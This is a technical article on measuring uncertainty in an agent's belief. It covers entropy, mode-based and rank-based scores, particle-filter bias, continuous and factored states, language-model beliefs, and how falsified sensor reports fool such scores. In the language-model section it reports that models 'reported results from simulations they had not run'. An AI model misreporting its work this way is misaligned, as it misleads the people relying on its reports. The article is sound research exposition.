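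In the Tiger problem, two reports leave the agent with a belief of 0.970 in one state about three times in four, and with an evenly split belief otherwise. The average entropy is 0.400 bits, and the agent's best guess is wrong 15% of the time. Given that error rate, Fano's inequality limits the average entropy to at most h(0.15), or 0.610 bits. Designers more often use the inequality in the other direction, to get a minimum error rate from an entropy. An average entropy of 0.400 bits over two states implies an error rate of at least 7.9%. This bound is well below the actual 15%, but calculating it doesn't require knowing how the agent guesses.

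This minimum applies to real errors only if the agent's model is correct. An agent that underrates its sensor has a higher entropy than it should, and may make fewer errors than the inequality seems to allow. If the list of states is fixed and finite, the conditional entropy must go to zero when the error probability does, but it need not if the list can grow. For example, an agent could be 99% sure of one state while 2³⁰⁰ others equally share the last 1%, and its entropy would be 3.08 bits, more than belief Q's.

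### Each score as an expected loss

The scores disagree because each is the loss that an agent should expect in a different task. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, set this out for decision problems in general. An agent chooses an act a, and the world then reveals the true state s. The agent suffers a loss L(s, a). If it relies on its belief, it picks the act with the lowest expected loss, and that lowest value is what they call the generalized entropy of the belief:

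$$H_L(b) = \min_a \sum_s b(s)\,L(s,a)$$

They work through several losses, including logarithmic, Brier, zero-one and squared-error loss. Expected rank fits the same formula if the act is an order in which to check the states and the loss is the number of checks.

| Task | Loss if the true state is s | Best response | Expected loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a probability for every state | surprisal of s under the report | report the belief itself | entropy | 1 | 1.771 |
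| Report a probability for every state | Brier score of the report | report the belief itself | Gini impurity | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Name one state | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | name the mode | 1 − b_max | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Check states until the true one turns up | number of checks | check in order of probability | expected rank | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Estimate a position | squared distance from s | give the average position | variance | 0.25 | 2.0 |

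Under logarithmic loss, an agent can't lower its expected loss by exaggerating its confidence. If an agent with belief B reports (0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) instead, its expected loss, calculated under B, rises from 1.771 to 2.220 bits. Zero-one loss doesn't penalize this exaggeration, because the agent names cell 1 either way. With belief A, the agent can name either of the two tied cells, or choose between them at random, for the same expected zero-one loss.

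The loss account also explains why so many of these scores are concave. As with expected rank, each fixed act has an expected loss that is linear in the belief, and the minimum of linear functions is always concave. If the model is correct, an observation can't make such a score worse on average, because the agent can always ignore it and act as before.

Conversely, under some regularity conditions, Grünwald and Dawid construct a decision problem whose expected loss is a given concave function. So a designer who picks a concave score has in effect picked a task, even without having one in mind. Min-entropy is not concave, so it is not the expected loss for any task. One minus the margin isn't either, because it fails the majorization test and so isn't concave. Grünwald and Dawid note that DeGroot in 1962 and Rao in 1982 had already proposed concave functions as general measures of uncertainty.

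The main theorem of Grünwald and Dawid gives a practical meaning to the largest entropy for a given b_max. Suppose an operator knows that cell 1 has a probability of 0.6 but knows nothing about the other four, and has to report a probability for each. Reporting belief B gives an expected surprisal of

0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 3.322 = 1.771 bits

whatever the true probabilities of the other four cells are. Any other report does worse than this in some case. The belief with the most entropy is thus the safest report, and its entropy is the expected loss that the operator can guarantee. The theorem extends this match between maximum entropy and the smallest worst-case loss to many other losses, each with its own generalized entropy. Grünwald and Dawid do not recommend guarding against the worst case as a general principle, and they point out that maximum-entropy reasoning can conflict with Bayesian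 updating.

### Choosing a score for a decision

If a robot must commit once to a single state and all mistakes are equally bad, it should use b_max. If some mistakes are worse than others, no label-free score is adequate, and the robot should compute the expected loss of each action directly from the belief.

Expected rank suits a search in which each check covers one state and shows for certain whether it is the true one. For a rescue robot that can search only eight rooms before its battery runs out, the relevant measure is S₈, its chance of success. Belief Q is better for this robot than belief P, because it is certain to succeed under Q but fails one time in ten under P. If the battery lasted for only seven rooms, P would be better.

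Entropy is harder to match to a physical task. Grünwald and Dawid name coding and Kelly gambling as cases where logarithmic loss is clearly appropriate. Coding aims to transmit the true state in as few bits as possible, and Kelly gambling is a betting method that aims for the fastest long-run growth of a gambler's money. Entropy is also a reasonable choice when a program passes its belief to other programs whose tasks are unknown, because surprisal penalizes errors in any of the probabilities, whereas zero-one loss depends only on the mode.

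A search resembles coding when a single test can rule out a whole group of states. An agent with belief P then tests for the mode first. One time in ten it needs about 20 more tests, each of which halves the remaining list, so it averages about 3 tests, the same as for belief Q. If the agent must check states one at a time, it needs about 50,001 checks on average for P and 4.5 for Q. Entropy is only a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no tests, so designers should not use it to estimate the length of a search by a robot that can only look in one place at a time.

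The general argument for matching scores to tasks comes from work on classifiers. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) distinguishes the loss that defines an uncertainty score from the loss that measures performance on the task. Its example is selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only the cases it is least uncertain about, so only how the cases rank by uncertainty matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) calls one loss better aligned with the task than another if the uncertainty score it defines leads to a strictly lower expected task loss.

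The corridor beliefs show how much it can matter to match the measure to the task. Suppose a robot has belief A in half of its cases and belief B in the other half, and it can pass half of all cases to a human operator. If its task is to name the right cell, it should keep the B cases, in which it is wrong 40% of the time. If it selected by entropy, it would keep the A cases and be wrong 50% of the time. If its task is to find an object by checking cells, it should keep the A cases, which take 1.5 checks on average, compared with 2.0 for the B cases.

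### Published comparisons

No published experiment appears to test entropy, mode-based and rank-based scores on the same agent, or to call such scores "belief trustworthiness" or "belief untrustworthiness". One may exist, since the relevant work is scattered over several fields. The comparison here therefore relies on derivation, though two planning papers do compare entropy with b_max.

Eck and Soh (2012), in *Evaluating POMDP Rewards for Active Perception*, simulate a mining robot that must identify each mine's mineral as gold, silver or uranium. An advanced sensor is right 80% of the time and deducts 5 points per use, while a basic one is right 50% of the time and deducts 2. Drilling for the right mineral earns 100 points, but drilling for the wrong one loses 500 and destroys the mine. Their two belief-based rewards are negative expected entropy, with the number of states as the logarithm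 base, and the expected value of b_max, which they call the top belief.

Across 600 mines and 30 repetitions, agents with belief-based rewards performed consistently however many steps ahead they planned, but they earned less than agents with ordinary task rewards when both planned further ahead. Agents with a weighted mix of task reward and negative entropy did best. Eck and Soh discuss the two belief-based rewards as one group, so their analysis does not show whether entropy or b_max works better.

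The rewards in this simulation do show where an entropy threshold would go wrong. Drilling for the most probable mineral is better on average than doing nothing when

100 b_max − 500 (1 − b_max) > 0, or b_max > 0.833.

Drilling loses 8 points on average under the belief (0.82, 0.18, 0) and gains 10 under (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). But the first belief has lower entropy, 0.680 bits compared with 0.760. Any entropy threshold that allowed the robot to drill in the profitable case would also allow it in the unprofitable one.

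In *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Target Localization*, Dressel and Kochenderfer (2017) plan the flight of a small drone that searches for a radio source. They reward the drone for a high b_max instead of a low entropy, partly because b_max is easier to compute with. One linear function per state represents b_max exactly, whereas a close approximation of entropy can take an enormous number of them. They also report Araya's (2013) finding that an agent planning with a coarse approximation of entropy could end up with more entropy over time than one planning with b_max. The approximation causes this, since an agent that optimised entropy exactly would by definition do at least as well on entropy.

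Dressel and Kochenderfer add that people can interpret b_max directly as the chance of being right, while an entropy of 2 nats (2.885 bits) is harder to interpret. They are also wary of combining scores into a summary for the planner. Some earlier planners reduced the belief to its entropy and the position of its mode, but different beliefs can share both, and the lost information can lead to worse decisions.

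One drawback of b_max as a reward is that the drone earns something even when its belief is uniform, so it may settle for small rewards early on instead of working towards a concentrated belief. Dressel and Kochenderfer therefore also consider a reward with a cutoff c:

$$\rho(b) = \max\left(\frac{b_{\max}-c}{1-c},\; 0\right)$$

With a cutoff of 0.5, belief A earns 0 and belief B earns 0.2. This reward equals the best expected score for an agent that can either decline to guess or name a state. Declining scores 0, a correct guess gains 1 point, and a wrong guess loses c/(1 − c) points, where c is the cutoff. At a cutoff of 5/6, the loss is five times the gain, as it is when the mining robot drills. For that robot's choice between drilling and waiting, the reward at this cutoff is therefore the expected payoff divided by 100.

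## Scoring a belief that is only approximated

Few agents outside small test problems hold an exact belief. A robot's map may have millions of states, and an agent built on a language model may have no list of states. Such agents compute their scores from an approximation, which can raise or lower a score even when the evidence has not changed.

### Few particles look like certainty

Many programs use a particle filter, which replaces the list of probabilities with a set of sample states called particles. The share of particles in a state stands for its probability. After each action and observation, the filter moves every particle according to the transition model and weights it by how likely the observation is in its new state. When many weights are small, the filter resamples by copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones.

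A single particle always has an entropy of 0 and a b_max of 1, whatever the exact belief is. Two particles drawn from belief B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) land in the same cell with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4, which also gives an entropy of 0. Otherwise they land in different cells, and the entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy is therefore 0.6 bits, about a third of the entropy of B. The table gives averages for belief B and for a uniform belief over the five cells.

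| Particles | Entropy, belief B (bits) | b_max, belief B | Entropy, uniform (bits) | b_max, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.433 | 0.604 | 1.984 | 0.376 |
| exact belief | 1.771 | 0.6 | 2.322 | 0.2 |

The particle shares equal the exact probabilities on average, but they fluctuate around them. Entropy is concave, so these fluctuations make it too low on average. The expected rank is also concave, and with two particles it averages 1.3 for belief B instead of 2.0. b_max is convex, so it is too high on average. With ten particles, b_max is almost right for belief B, where one state is clearly the most likely, but nearly double the correct value for the uniform belief. A credible set can't contain more states than there are particles.

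*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy computed from sample frequencies is too low on average, by roughly (K − 1)/2N nats for K states and N independent samples. For belief B and ten particles, this is 0.289 bits, compared with an actual shortfall of 0.338 bits. The standard Miller–Madow correction, which *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) describes, adds a similar term but replaces K with the number of distinct states in the sample. The correction is therefore zero when all the particles sit in one state, which is the most misleading case.

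*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that more particles help only if they greatly outnumber the states. A thousand particles drawn from a uniform belief over a thousand states give an entropy estimate about 0.83 bits too low, and the error is the same with a million particles and a million states.

Resampling makes the problem worse because the copies are not independent samples. Suppose a robot with belief A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) stands still and observes nothing, and its filter has one particle in each of the two cells. If the filter resamples by drawing two copies at random, both come from the same cell half the time, and the robot then becomes certain of its position without any new evidence. With N particles, each such resampling multiplies the average Gini impurity by 1 − 1/N, so a filter with 100 particles loses half its impurity,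 on average, after 69 resamplings. Filters that resample only when the weights are uneven lose it more slowly. The loss isn't visible in the final set, where all particles have equal weight, but a second run with different random numbers may reveal it by being just as certain of the other cell.

Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, call this collapse impoverishment. They note that the usual remedies only slow it, because every new particle still descends from the surviving ones. Their planner instead stores each belief as a vector, and a trained network generates new particles from it at every update. This keeps the collapse from building up from step to step, although a single very sharp observation can still eliminate most of the possible states.

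### Waiting for particles, or adding them

Planners face the same problem many times over, because they build a tree of possible futures and keep a separate set of particles at each node. Deep nodes may have only one or two. The planner POMCPe, from *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, uses entropy to decide which actions to explore in this tree. To the usual estimate of an action's value it adds a bonus of

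$$e\,\frac{\Delta H}{\sqrt{\log N}}$$

where ΔH is the largest entropy reduction found in the tree under that action, N is the number of times the planner has tried the action, and e is a weight.

The paper tests POMCPe on a robot that starts in one of two identical hallways. A room at the top of each hallway has a reward of 100 on one side and a penalty of 100 on the other, and the sides are swapped between the hallways. Only a detour down a side corridor reveals which hallway the robot is in, so the exact belief has an entropy of 1 bit until the robot takes it. But a node reached by only one particle has an entropy of 0, so an ordinary step forward can seem to reveal the hallway. With the weight of 500 used in the experiments, and natural logarithms, a false reduction of 1 bit under an action tried ten times would add about 228 points, more than twice the reward for the goal.

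POMCPe therefore passes an entropy reduction up the tree only after a minimum number of particles have gone through the action. Below the minimum, the immediate reduction still counts towards the bonus, so the protection is partial. The paper doesn't state the minimum or test the planner without one, so its results don't show how much the minimum helps. In 100 runs with short hallways, POMCPe earned 82.4 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the same planner without entropy and 88 for the best policy. With longer hallways, it reached the reward in 95% of runs, compared with 62% without entropy, but it wandered so much that its time-discounted return was lower.

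A fixed minimum number of particles is hard to choose because the number needed depends on how many states are plausible, which differs from node to node. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, add a particle to a node and update its entropy at every visit. They prove that, with suitable rules for choosing actions and observations, the number of visits to every node keeps growing, so that early errors in entropy get corrected. The proof doesn't establish how accurate an entropy estimate is when planning time runs out.

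Benchetrit and colleagues' results show that relying on entropy early in planning can hurt performance. In a task where the reward is the reduction in uncertainty about the robot's position, their planner scored 29.0 with a tenth of a second to plan, while a planner that gives each node a fixed number of particles scored 36.7. With a full second, theirs scored 45.9 and the other scored 38.7. They attribute the slow start to poor beliefs at new nodes.

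### Continuous states

When positions are continuous, two particles almost never coincide, and counting particles per state stops working. A hundred equally weighted particles in different places have an entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and a b_max of 0.01, whether they lie within a centimetre of each other or all over a building. Benchetrit and colleagues therefore use an estimator that also takes account of how likely the transition model makes each particle's position. It estimates the differential entropy of the belief's density f:

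$$h(f) = -\int f(x)\,\log_2 f(x)\,dx$$

Differential entropy resembles Shannon entropy, but it depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere in a two-metre stretch of corridor, h is log₂ 2 = 1 bit in metres, 7.64 bits in centimetres and −8.97 bits in kilometres. A threshold on h is therefore meaningless unless the unit of measurement is stated. As the stretch shrinks to a point, h falls without limit, so complete certainty has no finite score that could be used for normalisation.

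Changes in entropy are safer because they don't depend on the unit. Halving the stretch removes 1 bit whether distance is in metres or centimetres, so a reward for reducing entropy is the same in both. The reward does depend on which variable the program stores. Suppose one belief makes an obstacle equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5 km away, and another makes it equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 km away. Their entropies are −1 and −1.32 bits, so the second is more concentrated. If the program stores squared distance to avoid computing square roots, the entropies become −2.44 and −0.33 bits, and the first belief has the lower entropy.

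Changing the variable can also move the mode. Let the density of the distance r, in kilometres, be 6r(1 − r) between 0 and 1. It peaks at 0.5 km. The density of the squared distance u = r² is 3(1 − √u), which peaks at 0. The best guess moves from half a kilometre away to right next to the robot, although the probability that the obstacle lies in any given region is unchanged. The height of the peak can't replace b_max either, because it depends on the unit of distance. For r, it is 1.5 per kilometre or 0.0015 per metre.

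Ranks are defined only after someone divides the space into cells, and they depend on the cells chosen. For the two-metre stretch, the expected rank is 1.5 with metre-long cells and 100.5 with centimetre cells. A designer can avoid these problems by using a measure with a physical scale, such as the probability that the robot is within 10 cm of its estimated position. This probability is the same in any unit, and the designer can choose the distance based on the width of the gap the robot has to pass through.

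### States made of several variables

A state often consists of many parts, such as whether each of several cells contains an object. The number of combinations grows so fast that programs often keep a separate distribution, or marginal, for each part. Solinas and colleagues give an example with two cells. In one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, and either is equally likely. In the other, both or neither are occupied, with equal probability. Each cell has a 0.5 chance of being occupied under both beliefs, so the marginals are identical, yet the beliefs share no possible state. An action that works only when both cells are occupied would never work under the first belief but would work half the time under the second.

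Each belief has an entropy of 1 bit. A program that treats the cells as independent gets 2 bits and a b_max of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so it understates the confidence. The sum of the marginal entropies is never less than the entropy of the whole belief, and the difference measures how strongly the parts depend on each other. If ten cells are equally likely to be all occupied or all empty, the marginal entropies sum to 10 bits, but the true entropy is still 1 bit.

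Looking at the parts of a belief one by one can also make it seem too certain. If an agent is 95% sure of each of 20 independent facts, the probability that it is right about all of them is 0.36. Combining the best guesses for the parts can also produce an impossible state. If exactly one of three cells holds an object and each is equally likely, each cell has a 2/3 probability of being empty, so the best guess for each is "empty", but all three cannot be empty.

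These errors affect planning as well as scoring. The earlier planner BetaZero trains its networks on the average and standard deviation of each particle feature, so it can't distinguish the two-cell beliefs. Solinas and colleagues add a record of which values occur together. In a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts and food, networks using their representation predicted returns more accurately than networks using averages and standard deviations from a filter with 16 times as many particles.

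### Language models: from answers to hidden states

An agent built on a language model usually has no explicit belief to score, and its uncertainty is implicit in how it responds to a text. Semantic entropy was an early step towards measuring this uncertainty, and became widely known in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups answers with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Ten answers that fall into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.771 bits, the same as belief B.

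Semantic entropy is estimated from samples, so it has the same bias as a particle filter. If the model's probabilities over meanings were those of belief B, ten answers would give 1.433 bits on average. Semantic entropy also concerns the answer to only one question. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that work on confidence in single answers leaves open whether a model can track a hidden state over many steps.

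More recent work makes the belief explicit, most simply by prompting a model to state it. *Value of Information* (2026) prompts a model for a probability distribution over the hidden factors in a task, then prompts it again for each answer a user might give to a question. These distributions can be used to decide which questions are worth asking, but only if the model's probabilities change correctly with each answer.

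Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this against exact Bayesian calculation. In their main test, a model identifies an invented protein as one of eight classes from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt contains the starting probabilities and the full statistical model, so each step has a single correct belief. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra surprisal from using the model's probabilities instead of the correct ones. For example, if the correct belief over five states is B and the model answers (0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025), the divergence is 2.220 − 1.771 = 0.449 bits.

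All five models did badly when they answered without reasoning first. The newer ones often ranked the right class first but gave it too much or too little probability, which made their entropy and b_max wrong. The final probability on the true class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the correct belief when it was switched on. In a harder version that requires simulation, models identified the need for it but reported results from simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the exact agent once it could run code.

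The test of consistency between conversations may matter more for a monitor. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers obeyed the rules of probability. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in three of the 30 cases and Gemma 4 in one. A monitor that opens a new chat to ask about an agent's belief may therefore get probabilities that are inconsistent with those the agent is using.

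### Storing the belief outside the model

Another approach is to keep the belief in a separate program. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested GPT-4o on the Tiger problem. With a program that computes the exact belief, GPT-4o opened the right door in 38 of 40 episodes. It succeeded in 32 of 40 both with a belief written in ordinary language and with no belief, because in both cases it opened a door without listening further. On a network-attack task with 64 states, the three agents' returns were too close to tell them apart.

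On both tasks in this small experiment, the agent with the lowest average entropy was also the most accurate by average Brier score, and the agent with the highest average entropy was the least accurate. The agent with the exact belief had the lowest entropy and best Brier score on the Tiger problem, but the highest entropy and worst Brier score on the attack task, so maintaining a correct belief did not guarantee a concentrated one.

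The written belief on the Tiger problem had an average entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, so it gave each door a probability of 0.5. Yet the agent chose the right door 80% of the time. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a test of whether a stated belief guides an agent's actions. If it does, the actions should provide no further information about the true state once the stated belief is known. Here they provide a lot, so either the text did not express what guided the choice or the scoring did not capture what the text expressed. In both cases, the entropy did not predict how the agent would act.

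*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) addresses this gap by estimating the model's beliefs from its actions, counting how often it proposes each option for each component of a molecule. According to the paper, treating components separately loses the relationships between them, which is the same problem that marginals have.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, store uncertain conclusions in an agent's long-term memory. If a web service times out, an ordinary memory may record that the service has failed, and the agent then never tries it again. Their system, BeliefMem, also keeps alternatives such as a temporary limit on requests, each with its own probability p. New support of strength Δ raises p to

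$$p' = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\big)$$

For example, a conclusion that starts at 0.7 and receives support of strength 0.7 twice rises to 0.91 and then to 0.973. The rule treats each observation as new evidence, even if both timeouts came from a single short outage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) corrects for this double counting by raising each likelihood to a power below 1. If two reports in the Tiger problem come from the same growl, a power of one half keeps the belief at 0.85, whereas the ordinary update would raise it to 0.970.

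BeliefMem's confidence scores need not add up to 1 (two competing conclusions can both score 0.8), so entropy and expected rank don't apply to them directly. An observation that supports a rival conclusion lowers a conclusion's score to 0.25, whether one or fifty earlier observations supported it. Liao and colleagues describe the scores as a means of ranking and updating conclusions, not as calibrated probabilities. They tested the ranking and found that the true conclusion scored highest in 87.68% of cases once evidence had accumulated. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the system completed 59.9% of tasks with half of its memory data, compared with 54.0% for the best competing system. Neither result shows whether conclusions stored at 0.9 are true 90% of the time.

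The choice of external score matters when designers train a model to hold better beliefs. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) measures the quality of a belief by the probability it gives the true state. This score is easy to interpret, but using it to reward stated probabilities would encourage an agent to exaggerate its confidence. An agent whose belief is B expects to score 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4 by reporting B, but 0.6 by claiming to be certain of cell 1. Under surprisal or the Brier score, the agent gets its best expected score by reporting B.

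## Why a concentrated belief can still be wrong

Scoring an agent's reports by surprisal or the Brier score encourages it to report its belief honestly, but an honest report can still be false. An internal score cannot reveal this, because the belief itself determines the weight of each possible state.

### Why internal scores cannot detect a false belief

Take all the cases in which an agent holds belief b, and let q(s) be the proportion of them in which s is really the true state. The average surprisal over these cases is

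$$\sum_s q(s)\,\big(-\log_2 b(s)\big) \qquad\text{whereas the entropy is}\qquad \sum_s b(s)\,\big(-\log_2 b(s)\big)$$

The agent doesn't know q, so entropy uses b in its place, as do Gini impurity, 1 − b_max and the expected rank. Each correctly forecasts its external score if b equals q, but the agent can't tell from b alone whether they are equal.

Entropy is most misleading when the belief is concentrated on the wrong state. Suppose the tiger is on the right, but the agent has heard it twice on the left. The belief gives the true state a probability of only 0.030. That state's surprisal is 5.05 bits, but entropy weights surprisal by probability, so the state adds just 0.15 bits. After a third false report, its surprisal rises to 7.52 bits but its contribution drops to 0.04 bits, and the total entropy falls even though the belief has become less accurate.

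The margin also depends only on b, although it is not an average. Combining several internal scores doesn't help, because they are all calculated from the same probabilities.

### False reports in the Tiger problem

Zhang and Zhu tested how falsified observations affect an agent. They left the Tiger agent's model unchanged, so it still assumed that 85% of reports were correct. In separate conditions, they lowered the actual accuracy to 60%, replaced the reports with random ones, and made every report name the wrong door. The penalty for opening the tiger's door was 20 points, not 100. A run ended without a choice if the agent had not opened a door within 50 steps. Zhang and Zhu trained agents separately under each condition and recorded 1,000 test runs for each.

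| Reports | Accuracy | Right door | Wrong door | No choice | Average number of listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85% | 895 | 105 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Less accurate | 60% | 623 | 376 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Random | 50% | 488 | 479 | 33 | 5.20 |
| Always false | 0% | 0 | 999 | 1 | 1.28 |

When every report was false, the agent chose the wrong door in 999 of 1,000 runs and listened slightly less than with unaltered reports. The first false report gave the wrong door a probability of 0.85, and any further report agreed with it. Zhang and Zhu calculate that the probability of the true state can be up to 32 times lower after a false report than after a true one. The ratio is 5.7 for an agent that starts with a probability of 0.5 for the true state, and it approaches 32 when the agent already considers that state very unlikely.

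Random reports often contradict each other, which keeps the belief near 0.5. Zhang and Zhu calculate that two reports disagree with probability 0.5 if they are random, compared with 0.255 if they are unaltered. Disagreement can't fully explain the 5.20 listens, because agents whose reports were 60% accurate listened only 1.42 times, although two such reports disagree with probability 0.48. The agents trained separately, so they probably also learned different rules for when to stop listening.

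Zhang and Zhu did not compute entropy or any other measure of spread, so the values here are inferred from the update rule. After two reports, the entropy is 0.195 bits if they agree and 1 bit if they don't. The average would be 0.40 bits with unaltered reports, 0.58 with reports that are 60% accurate, 0.60 with random reports and 0.20 with always-false reports. Comparing these averages would reveal the random reports, but the always-false reports would appear the most trustworthy because their average entropy is the lowest.

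Even random reports are hard to notice if the monitor checks the score only when the agent opens a door. An agent that opens after a single report has an entropy of 0.610 bits under all four conditions. Random reports can be detected by how long the entropy stays high before the agent acts. When reports were 60% accurate, the average number of listens rose by less than 0.1 while the number of wrong choices more than tripled, so a monitor could easily miss that condition too.

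Zhang and Zhu's second experiment gives some support to this inference. A simulated rover checked from a distance whether rocks were worth sampling, and Zhang and Zhu counted how often a report changed the rover's belief about a rock. This happened after 26% of unaltered reports, 42% of random ones and 23% of always-false ones. A count of changed beliefs would therefore also have singled out the random reports and made the always-false ones look normal, even though the rover sampled no rocks when it received always-false reports.

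### False observations, wrong models and missing states

A concentrated belief can be wrong by bad luck, which happens about 3% of the time after two agreeing reports from a sound sensor. Systematic errors have three main causes.

One cause is false observations, which may come from a broken sensor or an attacker. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) proves that finding the best way to alter a robot's sensor readings within a fixed budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

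Another cause is a wrong model. Even when the sensor works normally, the agent can misjudge the sensor's accuracy or how the world changes. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) varied the sensor accuracy that agents assumed while keeping the real accuracy fixed. Agents that overestimated the accuracy observed less and succeeded less often, while those that underestimated it observed too much, which lowered their reward but hardly affected their success rate. The planner also rewards agents for gaining information, which partly protected the overconfident agents by keeping them observing.

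The Tiger problem has the same asymmetry. Suppose an agent opens a door when its belief exceeds 0.9. If it assumes its sensor is 85% accurate when the true figure is 60%, it opens once one side leads by two reports, and it is wrong 31% of the time. If it assumes 60% when the true figure is 85%, it waits for a lead of six. That takes 8.6 reports on average, instead of 2.7 with the correct figure, but the agent is wrong only about once in 33,000 runs. Low entropy from an overrated sensor is therefore more dangerous than high entropy from an underrated one.

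A belief stored outside a language model can also be concentrated and wrong. Chattopadhayay and Halder gave their belief program the correct model of each task, so their results don't show how it performs with a wrong model.

The third cause is a true state missing from the agent's list. Suppose the corridor robot is in an alcove that is not on its map, where its position sensor always reads "cell 1". The first reading produces belief B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The second raises the probability of cell 1 to 0.9, and the third to 0.982. Entropy falls from 1.771 to 0.669 and then to 0.167 bits, although the robot is not in any of the five cells. The update always rescales the probabilities of the listed states to sum to 1, so the belief cannot represent the possibility that none of them is correct. A listed state with probability 0 has the same problem, because Bayes' rule multiplies the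 old probability and can never raise it above 0.

A state can also be missing because the list merges it with another. Dixon's example is a market model with a single state for inflation. Inflation with strong growth and inflation with falling corporate earnings call for different investments, but the model cannot distinguish them.

The causes overlap, because false observations do harm only when the model doesn't account for them. An agent that knew its reports were always false would know after one report that the tiger was behind the other door. The causes are still worth separating because they need different fixes. Remeasuring a sensor's accuracy corrects a stable error but not an intermittent one. Neither better sensors nor better estimates of their accuracy will add a state that is missing from the model.

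### Balanced evidence or no evidence

A Tiger agent's belief can be (0.5, 0.5) whether it has heard nothing or an even split of reports, although a long even split would suggest that its hearing is poor. Chattopadhayay and Halder's program gives the language model only the current belief, not the log of past observations. The wording of the log therefore can't influence the model's choice, but the model also can't tell balanced evidence from no evidence. Another program with access to the log would have to check which it is.

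Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust* (2010), propose a score that reflects the amount of evidence. Their subject is how far one agent can rely on another, such as a seller in an online market. The unknown quantity is x, the probability that a dealing with the seller goes well. Before any dealings, every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good dealings and s bad ones, the density of x is

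$$f(x) = \frac{x^r(1-x)^s}{\int_0^1 y^r(1-y)^s\,dy}$$

Certainty is the distance of this density from the uniform one:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |f(x)-1|\,dx$$

This is again the total variation distance, but measured from complete ignorance, whereas 1 − b_max is measured from complete confidence in the best guess. After one good dealing, f(x) = 2x and c is 0.25. In another example from Wang and Singh, a bin holds N black and white balls. If someone knows that at least m are white and at least n are black, the certainty about the share of white balls is (m + n)/N.

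| Good and bad dealings | Observed share of good dealings | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Certainty rises with the amount of evidence and falls with the conflict in it. An earlier formula by Jøsang, t/(t + 1) for t dealings, depends only on the amount, so it gives 0.80 for any four dealings, however many were good. Wang and Singh combine certainty with the observed share of good dealings to get three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Five good and five bad dealings give (0.23, 0.23, 0.54). Fifty of each give (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), so the uncertainty is much lower even though the share of good dealings is the same.

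A Tiger agent could apply this score to its own hearing, since it learns whether its reports were right each time it opens a door. After 50 correct and 50 incorrect reports, it would estimate its accuracy at close to 50%, with a certainty of 0.70. It could conclude from this that it should stop relying on its hearing, which it could not conclude from a belief of 0.5 about the tiger.

Certainty can be high even when the evidence is false. If a seller's accomplices submit 100 fake good ratings, the certainty is 0.945. The formula also treats each dealing as independent, so repeated copies of one rating raise certainty as much as new ratings do.

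### Comparing predictions with observations

A belief about hidden states also predicts what the agent will observe next. The probability of an observation o after action a is the denominator in the belief update:

$$P(o) = \sum_{s'} O(s',a,o)\,\bar b(s')$$

The agent already calculates this number to rescale its belief, so a monitor can record it with almost no extra computation. If improbable observations keep arriving, something is wrong with the model or the sensor. This check does not require access to the true state, and it uses information that the belief does not contain, namely which observation arrived.

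The table shows a Tiger agent's belief over two sequences of six reports. The agent assumes its hearing is right 85% of the time and starts with a belief of 0.5.

| Report number | Mixed sequence | Probability of the report | Surprisal (bits) | Uniform sequence | Probability of the report | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.5 | 1.00 | left | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | left | 0.745 | 0.42 | left | 0.745 | 0.42 |
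| 3 | right | 0.171 | 2.55 | left | 0.829 | 0.27 |
| 4 | right | 0.255 | 1.97 | left | 0.846 | 0.24 |
| 5 | left | 0.5 | 1.00 | left | 0.849 | 0.24 |
| 6 | right | 0.255 | 1.97 | left | 0.850 | 0.23 |
| Total | | | 8.91 | | | 2.41 |

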